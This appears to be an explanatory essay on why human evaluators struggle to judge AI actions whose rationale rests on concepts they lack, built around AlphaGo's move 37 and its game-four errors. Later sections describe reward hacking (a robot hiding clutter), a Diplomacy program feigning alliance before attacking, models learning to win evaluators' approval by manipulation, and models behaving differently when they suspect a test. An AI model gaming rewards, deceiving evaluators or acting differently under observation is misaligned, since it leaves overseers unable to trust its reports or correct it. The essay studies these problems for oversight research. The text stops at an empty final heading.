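# Human evaluation of AI actions justified by concepts the evaluator lacks

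## Move 37 and what its judges could know

Humans have difficulty evaluating an AI's action when the reason for it rests on a concept they lack. This matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, because developers shape and control AI systems largely by judging what those systems do. The evaluator is whoever gives the verdict that rewards, allows or forbids an action, whether a person, a panel or another program. A concept here is a reusable piece of knowledge that lets its holder draw a distinction and act on it. For example, a doctor who has the concept of referred pain will check the heart of a patient who complains of arm pain. An evaluator without the relevant concept faces a conceptual gap, and may be unable to tell a very good action from a blunder.

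The standard example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players alive. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 struck experts as a mistake, but they later admired it. Three days afterwards, in the fourth game, AlphaGo again played moves that looked wrong, and these were in fact mistakes.

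### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Two Go players compete for territory (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*) by taking turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent surrounds and captures them. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a retelling by a teacher of machine learning at Cornell, puts a game at around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each. This gives a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions, more than 10²⁰⁰ times the size of the tree for chess. Nobody can check every continuation, so human players rely on inherited judgement about which shapes are good or bad.

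DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaGo two neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The first, the policy network, takes a position and gives each move a probability. The engineers began by training it to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. After this training alone, it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older open-source program that rarely beat the best amateurs. The engineers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat what earned reward. The network played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game they adjusted it to make its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved version won 85% of its games against Pachi.

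The second network, called the value network, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Ideally it would learn from the results of perfect play, but nobody has those. Dean explains that the engineers instead had the self-play policy play another 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who won.

During a match AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores some continuations and neglects others. Each simulation follows a line of play down to a new position. The value network scores that position, a faster and cruder policy may play the game out from there for a second estimate, and the result goes into the running average of every move along the line. In the design that DeepMind published in 2016, the search explores whichever move has the highest value of

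Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the imitation network gives it, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. The second term initially favors moves that a human would be likely to play. But √N keeps growing while n stays the same for a neglected move, so with enough simulations the search can try even a move that people almost never play. If the results are good, Q rises and the search returns to that move.

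Human opinion enters this procedure mainly through P. The value estimates come from wins and losses in self-play, so a pattern that every teacher warns against will still score well if it wins. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who led the research, describes the program as accumulating "micro discoveries" millions of times over. His best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, which learned from self-play without any human games. Over 40 days it found the joseki, the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. The program that played Lee had started from human moves, so it began closer to human habits, but self-play rewarded it for winning too.

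### Game two, 10 March 2016

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, the day after it won the first. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the right-hand side, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Silver recalls that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. The usual reason is that pressing from the fifth line gives the opponent too much territory along the edge.

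People first doubted whether AlphaGo had chosen the move. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, sat opposite Lee and placed the stones for the program, and according to Silver, players thought Huang had misplaced the stone. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9-dan) commenting in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, as though correcting an error. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, found the move strange at first and then beautiful. He told Wired that he had never seen a human play it.

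AlphaGo's developers were little better able to judge the move. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that Lucas Baker, a coworker narrating the game for the room, was taken aback and paused. Baker, who knew both Go and the technology, tried to work out aloud why AlphaGo had chosen the move. Those watching then spent an hour or two discussing what the plan "was or could be". Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply.

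At that moment, all these judges could see the whole board and knew the rule that the move broke, but they had no explanation of what the move was for. They also knew AlphaGo's record, which was short and ambiguous. It had won five games against Fan Hui, in which experts had also found errors, and one against Lee.

The judges learned less over the following hours than one might expect. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo was confident of victory from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. In the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a player following the game noted that at around move 150 a 9-dan commentator could still name almost no mistake by Lee. Commentators called AlphaGo's move 167 a blatant error because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. The professional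 An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move might instead be "a declaration of victory", because AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin and would give up points to make a win more certain. Lee resigned at move 211, and Physics World reported that he was "speechless".

DeepMind's best-known statistic about move 37 is the 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it, which its engineers estimated by looking inside the program. Dean traces the number to the imitation network, which predicts what a strong human would do. The number therefore measures how unusual the move was, not whether it was good.

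AlphaGo's win was some evidence that move 37 was good, but only weak evidence, because it was one move of 211. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that the stone proved to be in the right place about a hundred moves later. Opinion at the time was less settled. An Younggil called Lee's reply exquisite and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan whose verdict appears in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, grants that the stone later made Lee lose ground on the right side but denies that it won the game. It also asks who, other than AlphaGo, could check the human commentators. No stronger program was available to do so in March 2016, but in 2019 one of the stronger programs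 that followed, KataGo, chose the same move after one preparatory exchange (AI Sensei, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, 2019).

### Game four, 13 March 2016

By the fourth game, AlphaGo led 3–0. Its third win had persuaded An Younggil and his fellow analyst David Ormerod that the program was stronger than any known human player. Anyone judging by its record would now have trusted its odd moves more than on the day of move 37.

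For most of the first half, the record seemed a good guide. AlphaGo held a strong position, and commentators had begun to think Lee would lose. Then, at move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones. Gu Li, a Chinese 9-dan, had not seen it coming and called it a divine move. When AlphaGo answered at move 79, it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate collapsed only around move 87. Inverse quotes a message from DeepMind's Hassabis saying that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports his later correction that the mistake had come at move 79 and AlphaGo's evaluation had reflected it only about eight moves later.

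From move 87 to move 101 the program played one bad move after another. It resigned after move 180, when its estimated chance of winning had dropped below a preset threshold of 20%.

Reporters in the hall thought some of these moves looked more like mistakes than strategies, but move 37 had also looked that way at first. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* reports that AlphaGo kept making moves that week that a human would not consider, and that some commentators wondered whether they were mistakes, though they usually turned out to be merely unusual. This time Hassabis, who had access to AlphaGo's falling estimates when the commentators did not, told the public that move 79 was a genuine mistake.

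Ormerod thought moves 87 to 101 were typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make, and suspected that the search had discarded the important line before examining it properly. He had a concept for that kind of failure because older programs had failed in the same way, but no earlier game had given him or anyone else a concept for move 37.

Judges could not tell how good a move was from how unusual it was. Google gives Lee's move 78 the same chance of coming from a human as AlphaGo's move 37, 1 in 10,000. It was also unclear whether move 78, known as the "divine move", was sound. On the day of the game, a player posting as apetresc asked in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) whether it would have worked if AlphaGo had replied one point to the side. A move can win because the opponent mishandles it, which is another reason to be careful about judging a move's quality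 by its result.

AlphaGo's developers worried that a malfunction might have caused the loss, so Silver cancelled the next day's outing. The team searched for a bug but found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou wrote to IT Brew (2025), "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move." The same networks and kind of search, working as designed, produced both move 37 on Thursday and move 79 on Sunday.

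AlphaGo's defeat in game four did not make the professionals more suspicious of strange moves in general. In the assessments that Hassabis published that day, Redmond praised AlphaGo's play in the game as interesting and good, and the Korean 9-dan Song Taegon said people were starting to rethink moves they used to consider bad. Two days later, early in game five, AlphaGo played a move 48 that Redmond thought resembled the mistake in game four. DeepMind wrote in its report that the move "looked like a mistake, but could have been" something creative and effective. Hassabis afterwards called AlphaGo's early play a bad mistake. AlphaGo still won the game, after 280 moves.

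### Insight, error and manipulation

An unfamiliar action by an AI system may be an insight, an error, or manipulation. It is an insight if it is good for reasons the evaluator has not yet grasped, and manipulation if the system chose it for its effect on the evaluator's verdict.

An insight can look like an error even to experts who know that kind of action well. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals partly by overbetting, sometimes putting about $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Its creator Noam Brown, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, says that strong players had long ignored such bets because bad players made them for no reason. Libratus made them in the right spots with the right balance of hands. The professionals had a concept for the bet but lacked the finer distinction between a reckless overbet and a well-judged one.

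Programs still surprise Go players who have studied with them for years. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who spends more than ten hours a day with AI, lost the first game of his match against KataGo despite a two-stone head start. He said the third move was completely unexpected and had undone all his preparation, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. A PC Gamer headline reports a human win over an engine: *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

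Nobody judging move 37 had to consider whether it was meant to manipulate them, because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and the rules of Go decide who wins regardless of anyone's opinion. Most tasks have no such exact measure of success. A developer who wants a tidy house or a sound medical decision usually has to reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the desired outcome, such as a score, a rating or an approval. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward depends on minimising visible clutter, which can earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Scoring well on a proxy without achieving the outcome it stands for is called proxy gaming, and under reinforcement learning it is usually called reward hacking.

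When the proxy is an evaluator's approval, gaming it means influencing the evaluator. Suppose DeepMind had trained AlphaGo on professional commentators' ratings of each move instead of game results. The commentators would probably have rated Move 37 poorly, and training would have made such moves rarer. Moves that impressed them would have become more common whether or not they won games. An unusual move from that program might be a discovery, a blunder, or a move it played because unusual moves had come to impress the commentators. No one could tell from the board whether the move was a discovery or had been played to impress.

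In Gunboat Diplomacy, another board game, players command the powers of Europe before the First World War and may not talk, so they infer each other's intentions from troop movements. The expert Markus Zijlstra, playing Austria, saw Meta AI's program Diplodocus move into one of his home centres, which players often take as an act of war. The program then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its own units to support his, although this had no tactical use. Zijlstra read the orders as an offer of alliance and left himself slightly exposed, "at which point it immediately launched a crippling attack". He was an opponent, not an evaluator, and we cannot tell from his account whether the friendly orders were part of the attack from the start. But their only use was their effect on his judgement, which turned out to be wrong.

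The commentators in Seoul had to choose between only two of the three explanations, in a game that had fixed rules and would have a definite result within hours. They still could not choose with confidence during play. AlphaGo's own estimate would have helped them in the second game but misled them at move 79 of the fourth. How could they have known which explanation was right before the game ended?

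## Why checking fails when the concept is missing

More study of the board might have helped the judges of move 37, depending on what they lacked. An evaluator who lacks time, information or computing power can use more of it as soon as they get it. But more of any of these will help an evaluator who lacks a concept only if it happens to lead them to that concept.

### Missing resources and missing concepts

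Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was hard to judge mainly because the people judging it had too little time. Gu Li called it divine on the day. Michael Redmond was still going over the game the next day, and Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that careful review had convinced Redmond the move didn't work. He needed no new concept to reach that conclusion. Professionals know how to test such a move by working through the possible replies, but this can take longer than a live broadcast allows.

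An evaluator who lacks only information or computing power still knows what question to ask and would recognise the answer. A spectator at a poker table who can't see the cards can't tell a bluff from a strong hand, but could if shown the cards. Someone checking the product of two fifty-digit numbers with a pencil lacks computing power, which a calculator can supply. Similarly, a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no reader grasps the idea behind it.

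The people watching move 37 had enough information, but they didn't know what to calculate because they had no settled idea of what the stone was for.

With unlimited computing power, someone could search every continuation of a Go game and learn the value of any move without using concepts. Go has too many positions for anyone to do this, so players rely on concepts as shortcuts. For example, they use the belief that fifth-line shoulder hits give away too much territory in place of a search that nobody can carry out. Any search that stops early also needs a way to score the positions where it stops, and AlphaGo relied heavily on its value network for this. With DeepMind's hardware but not that network, the commentators could have searched many more positions, but they couldn't have scored them.

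### What kind of superiority move 37 showed

An AI system can outdo people in several ways, and only some of them leave evaluators without a concept. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), a study of DeepMind's self-taught chess program, names three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people don't have. It groups the last two together as "superhuman knowledge", with move 37 as its prominent example.

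Schut and colleagues test a concept by whether one agent can teach it to another, which then does better at some task. They ran their experiments on chess and never tested AlphaGo's move 37 this way, so the move is an illustration in their scheme rather than a finding.

A sceptic can reply that move 37 involved no new concepts. Every professional already knew what a shoulder hit was, and that a stone far from the edge gives up territory there in return for influence over the centre. Fan Hui found the move odd at first, but needed only about ten seconds to see how it worked with the 18 black stones on the board. Since he appreciated it that fast, he probably had most of the necessary concepts already. AlphaGo may only have searched further, through familiar ideas, along a line that people had dismissed.

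Fan's ten-second judgment is weaker evidence than it seems. He had just spent five months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers, so he may have picked up some of its concepts. He also saw how the stone fitted with the others, but that doesn't mean he knew it was worth the territory it gave up.

A further problem for the "deep search" part of the sceptical reading is that a recent version of KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search begins. The continuations aren't especially complicated, either. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will pay off over the next 50 to 100 moves, which neither a person nor a program can settle by calculation alone. AlphaGo did need its search to reach a move that its imitation network rated so unlikely, but the search kept returning to it only because the positions that followed scored well. Raw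 computation therefore explains how AlphaGo came to try the move better than it explains why AlphaGo rated the move highly.

The remaining possibilities are new reasoning over known ideas and new knowledge. Google DeepMind's (2017) description leans towards new reasoning, since it identifies AlphaGo's greatest strength as a lack of preconceptions rather than any single move or sequence. The chess research also points to new reasoning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) observed in an earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, that AlphaZero weights known concepts differently from people. In the later version, they report that the concepts they extracted often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and press the attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to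 begin a slow regrouping on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Any club player would know the idea of regrouping but be surprised to see it used there.

Researchers have also looked for unfamiliar concepts inside the networks, with mixed results. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from the trained network, although it had never seen a human game. A program that learns alone can evidently rediscover much of what people know about chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers.

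Schut and colleagues also measured the difference by feeding AlphaZero's network 17,184 positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games. They counted how many independent directions each set of games filled in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero's games filled more of them in two late layers, even though the raw positions from its games were less varied. This suggests that its games contain something that human games don't, but the measurement can't show whether that is a new idea or a new mixture of old ones.

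Move 37 looks most like new reasoning over known ideas, but it still exposed a conceptual gap for evaluators. As with Libratus's overbets in poker, professionals couldn't tell the rare fifth-line shoulder hit that works from the many that don't. The gap was probably narrower than the move's fame suggests, though it may be wider with the next system.

### Cases that a judge cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives the problem a simple mathematical form. For each case s that a judge might face, P(s) is what the judge perceives of it. Two cases s and s′ belong to the same cell if the judge perceives them identically, so that P(s) = P(s′). The cells form a partition, meaning that every case belongs to exactly one cell. Mahran assumes that whatever a judge does depends only on what the judge perceives of the case. A verdict f therefore has the form f(s) = g(P(s)),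 where g is the rule that turns perceptions into verdicts.

**Lemma.** If f(s) = g(P(s)) for every case, and P(s) = P(s′), then f(s) = f(s′).

**Proof.** If P(s) = P(s′), then g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)).

Suppose that a judge of shoulder hits registers only the line on which the stone lands. The judge has to rate three moves:

- Move A is on the fourth line and is good.
- Move B is on the fifth line and is good, because stones elsewhere support it.
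- Move C is on the fifth line and is bad, because nothing supports it.

The judge sees both B and C as just "fifth line". Rejecting fifth-line moves gets B wrong, and accepting them gets C wrong, so no rule g gets all three right, however long the judge takes to devise it. A judge who also registers support can get all three right.

Mahran's remedy is a sharper judge, one who draws more distinctions. A panel can be sharper than any of its members, but a new member helps only by telling apart two cases that no other member can, so ten judges who look only at the line are no better than one. Mahran uses this to explain two findings about language models that grade other models' answers. Yang and colleagues showed that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same, and Goel and colleagues showed that a judge gives higher marks to a model whose mistakes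 resemble its own. A judge who misses the relevant distinction can still pass an answer, and nothing about that pass shows that it means less.

The lemma is nearly a tautology, and it applies to move 37 less directly than it might seem. A Go professional can tell any two board positions apart. Mahran counts every distinction a judge can act on, however the judge arrives at it, so the professionals in Seoul had the finest possible partition and the lemma ruled nothing out for them. They had trouble judging the move because they didn't know which differences between positions mattered. Mahran acknowledges that drawing a distinction isn't enough for competence, but the theory doesn't model what else is needed.

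The lemma applies to move 37 only if perception is defined more narrowly, as the position sorted by the concepts the professional actually uses. Good and bad fifth-line shoulder hits then fall into the same category and get the same verdict for as long as those concepts stay the same. The lemma doesn't limit how fast they can change, and Fan Hui's may have changed enough within ten seconds for him to judge the move differently.

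### Insight, error and manipulation in numbers

A judge who can't see whether an action is good can still ask how probable each explanation is. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Start with a prior probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, and divide by the total:

P(h | E) = P(E | h) · P(h) / Σₖ P(E | k) · P(k)

Here h is one explanation, E is the evidence, and the sum runs over all the explanations k.

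The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI system proposes a strange action, and its evaluators start with a 60% probability that such an action is an insight, 30% that it is an error and 10% that it is manipulation. They show it to experts, who say it looks wrong. If the experts lack the concept, an insight will often look wrong to them because it breaks a rule they trust. An error will look wrong too. So may an attempt at manipulation, if the audience remembers move 37 and has come to admire strangeness. Let the chance of looking wrong be 80% in all three cases. The probability of insight is then

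0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6

which is where it started. Error stays at 30% and manipulation at 10%. The 80% cancels out, as any other shared figure would, so the experts' opinion has told the evaluators nothing.

Experts who had the concept would be far more useful. If only 10% of insights looked wrong to them, against 90% of errors and 90% of manipulations, the same opinion would cut the probability of insight from 60% to 14%. Real experts usually fall in between. If 90% of errors looked wrong to them, against 80% of insights and 80% of manipulations, the probability of insight would fall only to 58%.

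Commentators on the fourth game reasoned roughly this way. According to ZME Science (2016), they would have called AlphaGo's odd moves mistakes if it hadn't already won with extremely unusual ones. Those wins had made them think an odd move was more likely to be insightful, and the look of the new moves did little to change that. Their caution was reasonable given what they knew, although the moves turned out to be mistakes.

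Evidence changes the probabilities only when it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Each row of this table starts again from 60%, 30% and 10% and adds one piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Chance if insight | Chance if error | Chance if manipulation | New probabilities (insight / error / manipulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger, separately trained program picks the same action | 70% | 10% | 10% | 91% / 7% / 2% |
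| The system's own estimate of success soon collapses | 5% | 50% | 5% | 16% / 81% / 3% |
| The system drops the action when it expects nobody to rate it | 5% | 5% | 60% | 29% / 14% / 57% |

In 2019, KataGo, a stronger program, supported move 37 by choosing nearly the same sequence. Separate training matters because a program that learned from the same data or judges as the program it is checking may share its mistakes.

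A collapse in a program's estimate of its winning chances, like the one Hassabis saw in the fourth game, is much better evidence of error than a steady estimate is of insight. AlphaGo's estimate stayed high for several moves after its mistake. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis explaining that when he said the program "thought" it was doing well, he meant only the output of its value network. AlphaGo's confidence therefore came from the same network that had misjudged the position.

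The test in the last row can expose manipulation, but insight remains twice as likely as error. The test also works only if the system expects nobody to rate the action, because a system that suspects a test may still choose the same action.

### When approval is the reward

The prior probability that AlphaGo would manipulate the commentators was close to zero, because its training rewarded only wins and its games against itself had no audience.

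AlphaGo could gain from Lee's mistakes, but not from the commentators'. Even so, its training gave it little reason to set traps for a human. Schut and colleagues note that people sometimes complicate a position to make their opponent go wrong, whereas a program trained by self-play plays as if its opponent will find the best reply. A trick that fools only people doesn't help a program beat a copy of itself. Move 37 unsettled Lee, but AlphaGo's training gave it no reason to choose the move for that effect.

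This changes once the evaluator's opinion is itself the reward. If the program is trained on the verdicts of the judge who registers only the line, moves B and C earn the same reward. Training then does not favor the good move, and the program may well learn the bad one if it is easier to find. A sharper judge who looks for support helps only as far as that judge can tell real support from apparent support. A move that merely looks supported will earn as much as one that is, and such moves matter more as training selects more heavily for the judge's verdict.

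Manipulation of this kind doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. Mahran recalls a problem that Christiano and colleagues described in 2021, in which developers train a model to answer an overseer's questions about what another model knows. The model might learn to report what is true, or it might equally learn to report what the overseer would believe. If the two kinds of answer agree throughout training, the reward can't favour the honest one. They differ later, on questions where the overseer's beliefs are wrong.

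Approval then becomes a reason to suspect manipulation. Experts who still lack the concept might approve of 20% of insights and 20% of errors, while a system that has learned their tastes might win their approval for 95% of its manipulations. Under the earlier priors, their approval would raise the probability of manipulation from 10% to about 35% and lower the probability of insight from 60% to 44%. Insight would still be twice as likely as error, because the experts approve of both at the same rate.

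## Judging an action by its results

Outcome feedback means rewarding or judging a system by what happens after it acts. Evaluators who can't judge a move in Go, for example, can still wait to see who wins the game. DeepMind's engineers trained AlphaGo largely this way, without anyone rating its moves. Winning is itself the goal in Go, so a program can't earn the reward without achieving what its developers want.

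### Results without reasons

Developers now use the same idea to train language models in mathematics and programming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such training, describes how a program compares a model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against a set of tests. The model can then learn from far more attempts than people could read, and its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone understands its reasoning.

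Medicine has relied on results for much longer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. They trust many treatments because of randomised trials. In these trials, researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. If the treated patients do better by more than luck would explain, researchers can conclude that the treatment probably caused the improvement, even if they don't know how.

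Doctors and researchers have often trusted medical theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only trials showed they were wrong. Researchers once gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers had reasons to think they would work. An evaluator who insists on an explanation may therefore turn down a good treatment and accept a bad one that has a convincing explanation.

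Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that hospitals should prefer a more accurate system to a more explainable one, as long as someone has tested its accuracy on the exact task it will perform. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why that condition matters. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average, which was correct only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away asthma patients who needed it.

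Critics cite this case as a reason to demand models that doctors can understand. Defenders answer that the network predicted deaths under existing care quite well, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. They have a point, but people noticed the danger because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. A model that had learned a similar pattern involving something doctors had no concept of might have passed every accuracy test and been used on patients.

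Critics also object that a more accurate system may not be better for patients. Doctors may ignore a system they don't understand, even after watching it perform well, or misread its output. A less accurate system that they do understand could then leave patients healthier. This is a good argument against judging a system by accuracy alone, but not against judging it by results, because a trial could compare patients' health under each system. Defenders of accuracy want such trials too.

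The comparison with drugs is also weaker because an AI system trained on a measurement can learn to affect the measurement itself, whereas aspirin is the same substance in the trial and in the clinic. Trials also test one treatment on many similar patients, but an AI system may take a strange action only once.

### Which move won the game?

A result usually follows from many actions, and working out how much each one contributed is known as credit assignment. AlphaGo played 106 moves in the second game against Lee. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that move 37 left AlphaGo's chance of winning at 50% or raised it to 52%. After a win, the probability that the move helped is

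0.52 / (0.52 + 0.50) ≈ 0.51

so the win has moved the evaluator from 50% to 51%.

Language models trained on results face the same difficulty. In one widely used method, which Yang and colleagues set out, a model makes several attempts at a problem and each attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training applies an attempt's score to every word in it, so it reinforces mistakes that the model made and fixed on the way to a correct answer, and it discourages good steps that came before the mistake in a wrong attempt.

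Over many problems these misplaced rewards tend to average out, because blunders are more common in failed attempts. AlphaGo's training worked for a similar reason. Its value network learned to judge positions from 30 million games, a far better basis than a single match in Seoul.

Evaluators could copy this approach by having strong programs play out the position after move 37 again and again. Suppose that players otherwise win from there exactly half the time and the move raises this to 52%. The evaluators want only a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% power). The standard formula gives the number of games they need:

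n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.52 · 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the chosen significance and power. If the evaluators don't already know the 50% figure and have to measure a rival move as well, they need about 9,800 games for each move. Detecting an advantage of one percentage point instead of two takes about four times as many games, while detecting a blunder that loses ten points takes about 200.

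Outcome feedback is therefore good at exposing large, frequent errors but slow to confirm small improvements. The slowness hardly matters in Go, where programs can play thousands of games against each other without hurting anyone. But no government can try an economic policy 4,900 times from the same starting point. Doctors get large enough samples by counting many patients as repetitions of one case, which is reasonable if the patients are alike in the ways that matter, but an evaluator who lacks the concept behind an action may not know which cases are alike.

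### Disasters too rare to see

An action can also do well on average and still go badly wrong once in a while. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, evaluators who have seen no failures can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving

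(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000 is still plausible after 1,000 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, or about 47,000 if one does. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. If people used it a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

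These numbers also hold only if the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the system can recognise a test. The AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the tools linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If a system behaves differently when it suspects a test, 30,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit only on its failure rate in tests.

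### When people know how it turned out

Evaluators with enough results may still misuse them. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether knowing how a decision turned out changes how people rate it.

In one experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The last eight students were also asked whether outcomes ought to count.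 Seven said no, but they still rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

One explanation is that a death makes people think harder about the risks. The second experiment tested this by asking 41 students how much weight they gave to arguments for and against each decision. The outcome reliably shifted those weights only when a physician had made the decision, but it shifted ratings of the decision even when the patient had made it. A change in which arguments people notice can therefore explain only part of the shift in ratings.

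The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so hidden skill could not affect the outcome. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. Even when he took the $200, they rated his decision higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

In the fourth experiment, participants also predicted how competent the physician would be in the future. Their predictions were about 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after good outcomes, although the instructions said that other staff performed the operations. The researchers had left out the ratings from people who thought outcomes should count.

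Baron and Hershey's last experiment included cases in which the better decision had the worse outcome. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In two versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. The classmate who won had switched after a red card, which was a poor choice because a red card suggests that the unknown deck holds plenty of them. The classmate who lost had switched after a black card, which made sense. Yet of the 29 students who read about the win, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and only 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

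The finding came from only twenty students, but it has held up in a larger study. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. The increase was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

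Evaluators should still consider results. Baron and Hershey deliberately gave their judges everything the decision-maker knew, so the outcome added no relevant information. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knows something the judge doesn't, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. An evaluator who lacks the concepts behind an AI's action also knows less than the decision-maker. The experiments suggest that such an evaluator will probably learn something from the result but give it too much weight. The same bias may partly explain Move 37's reputation, since AlphaGo went on to win, but the move would have been no worse if a later blunder had lost the game.

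### Discovery or exploit

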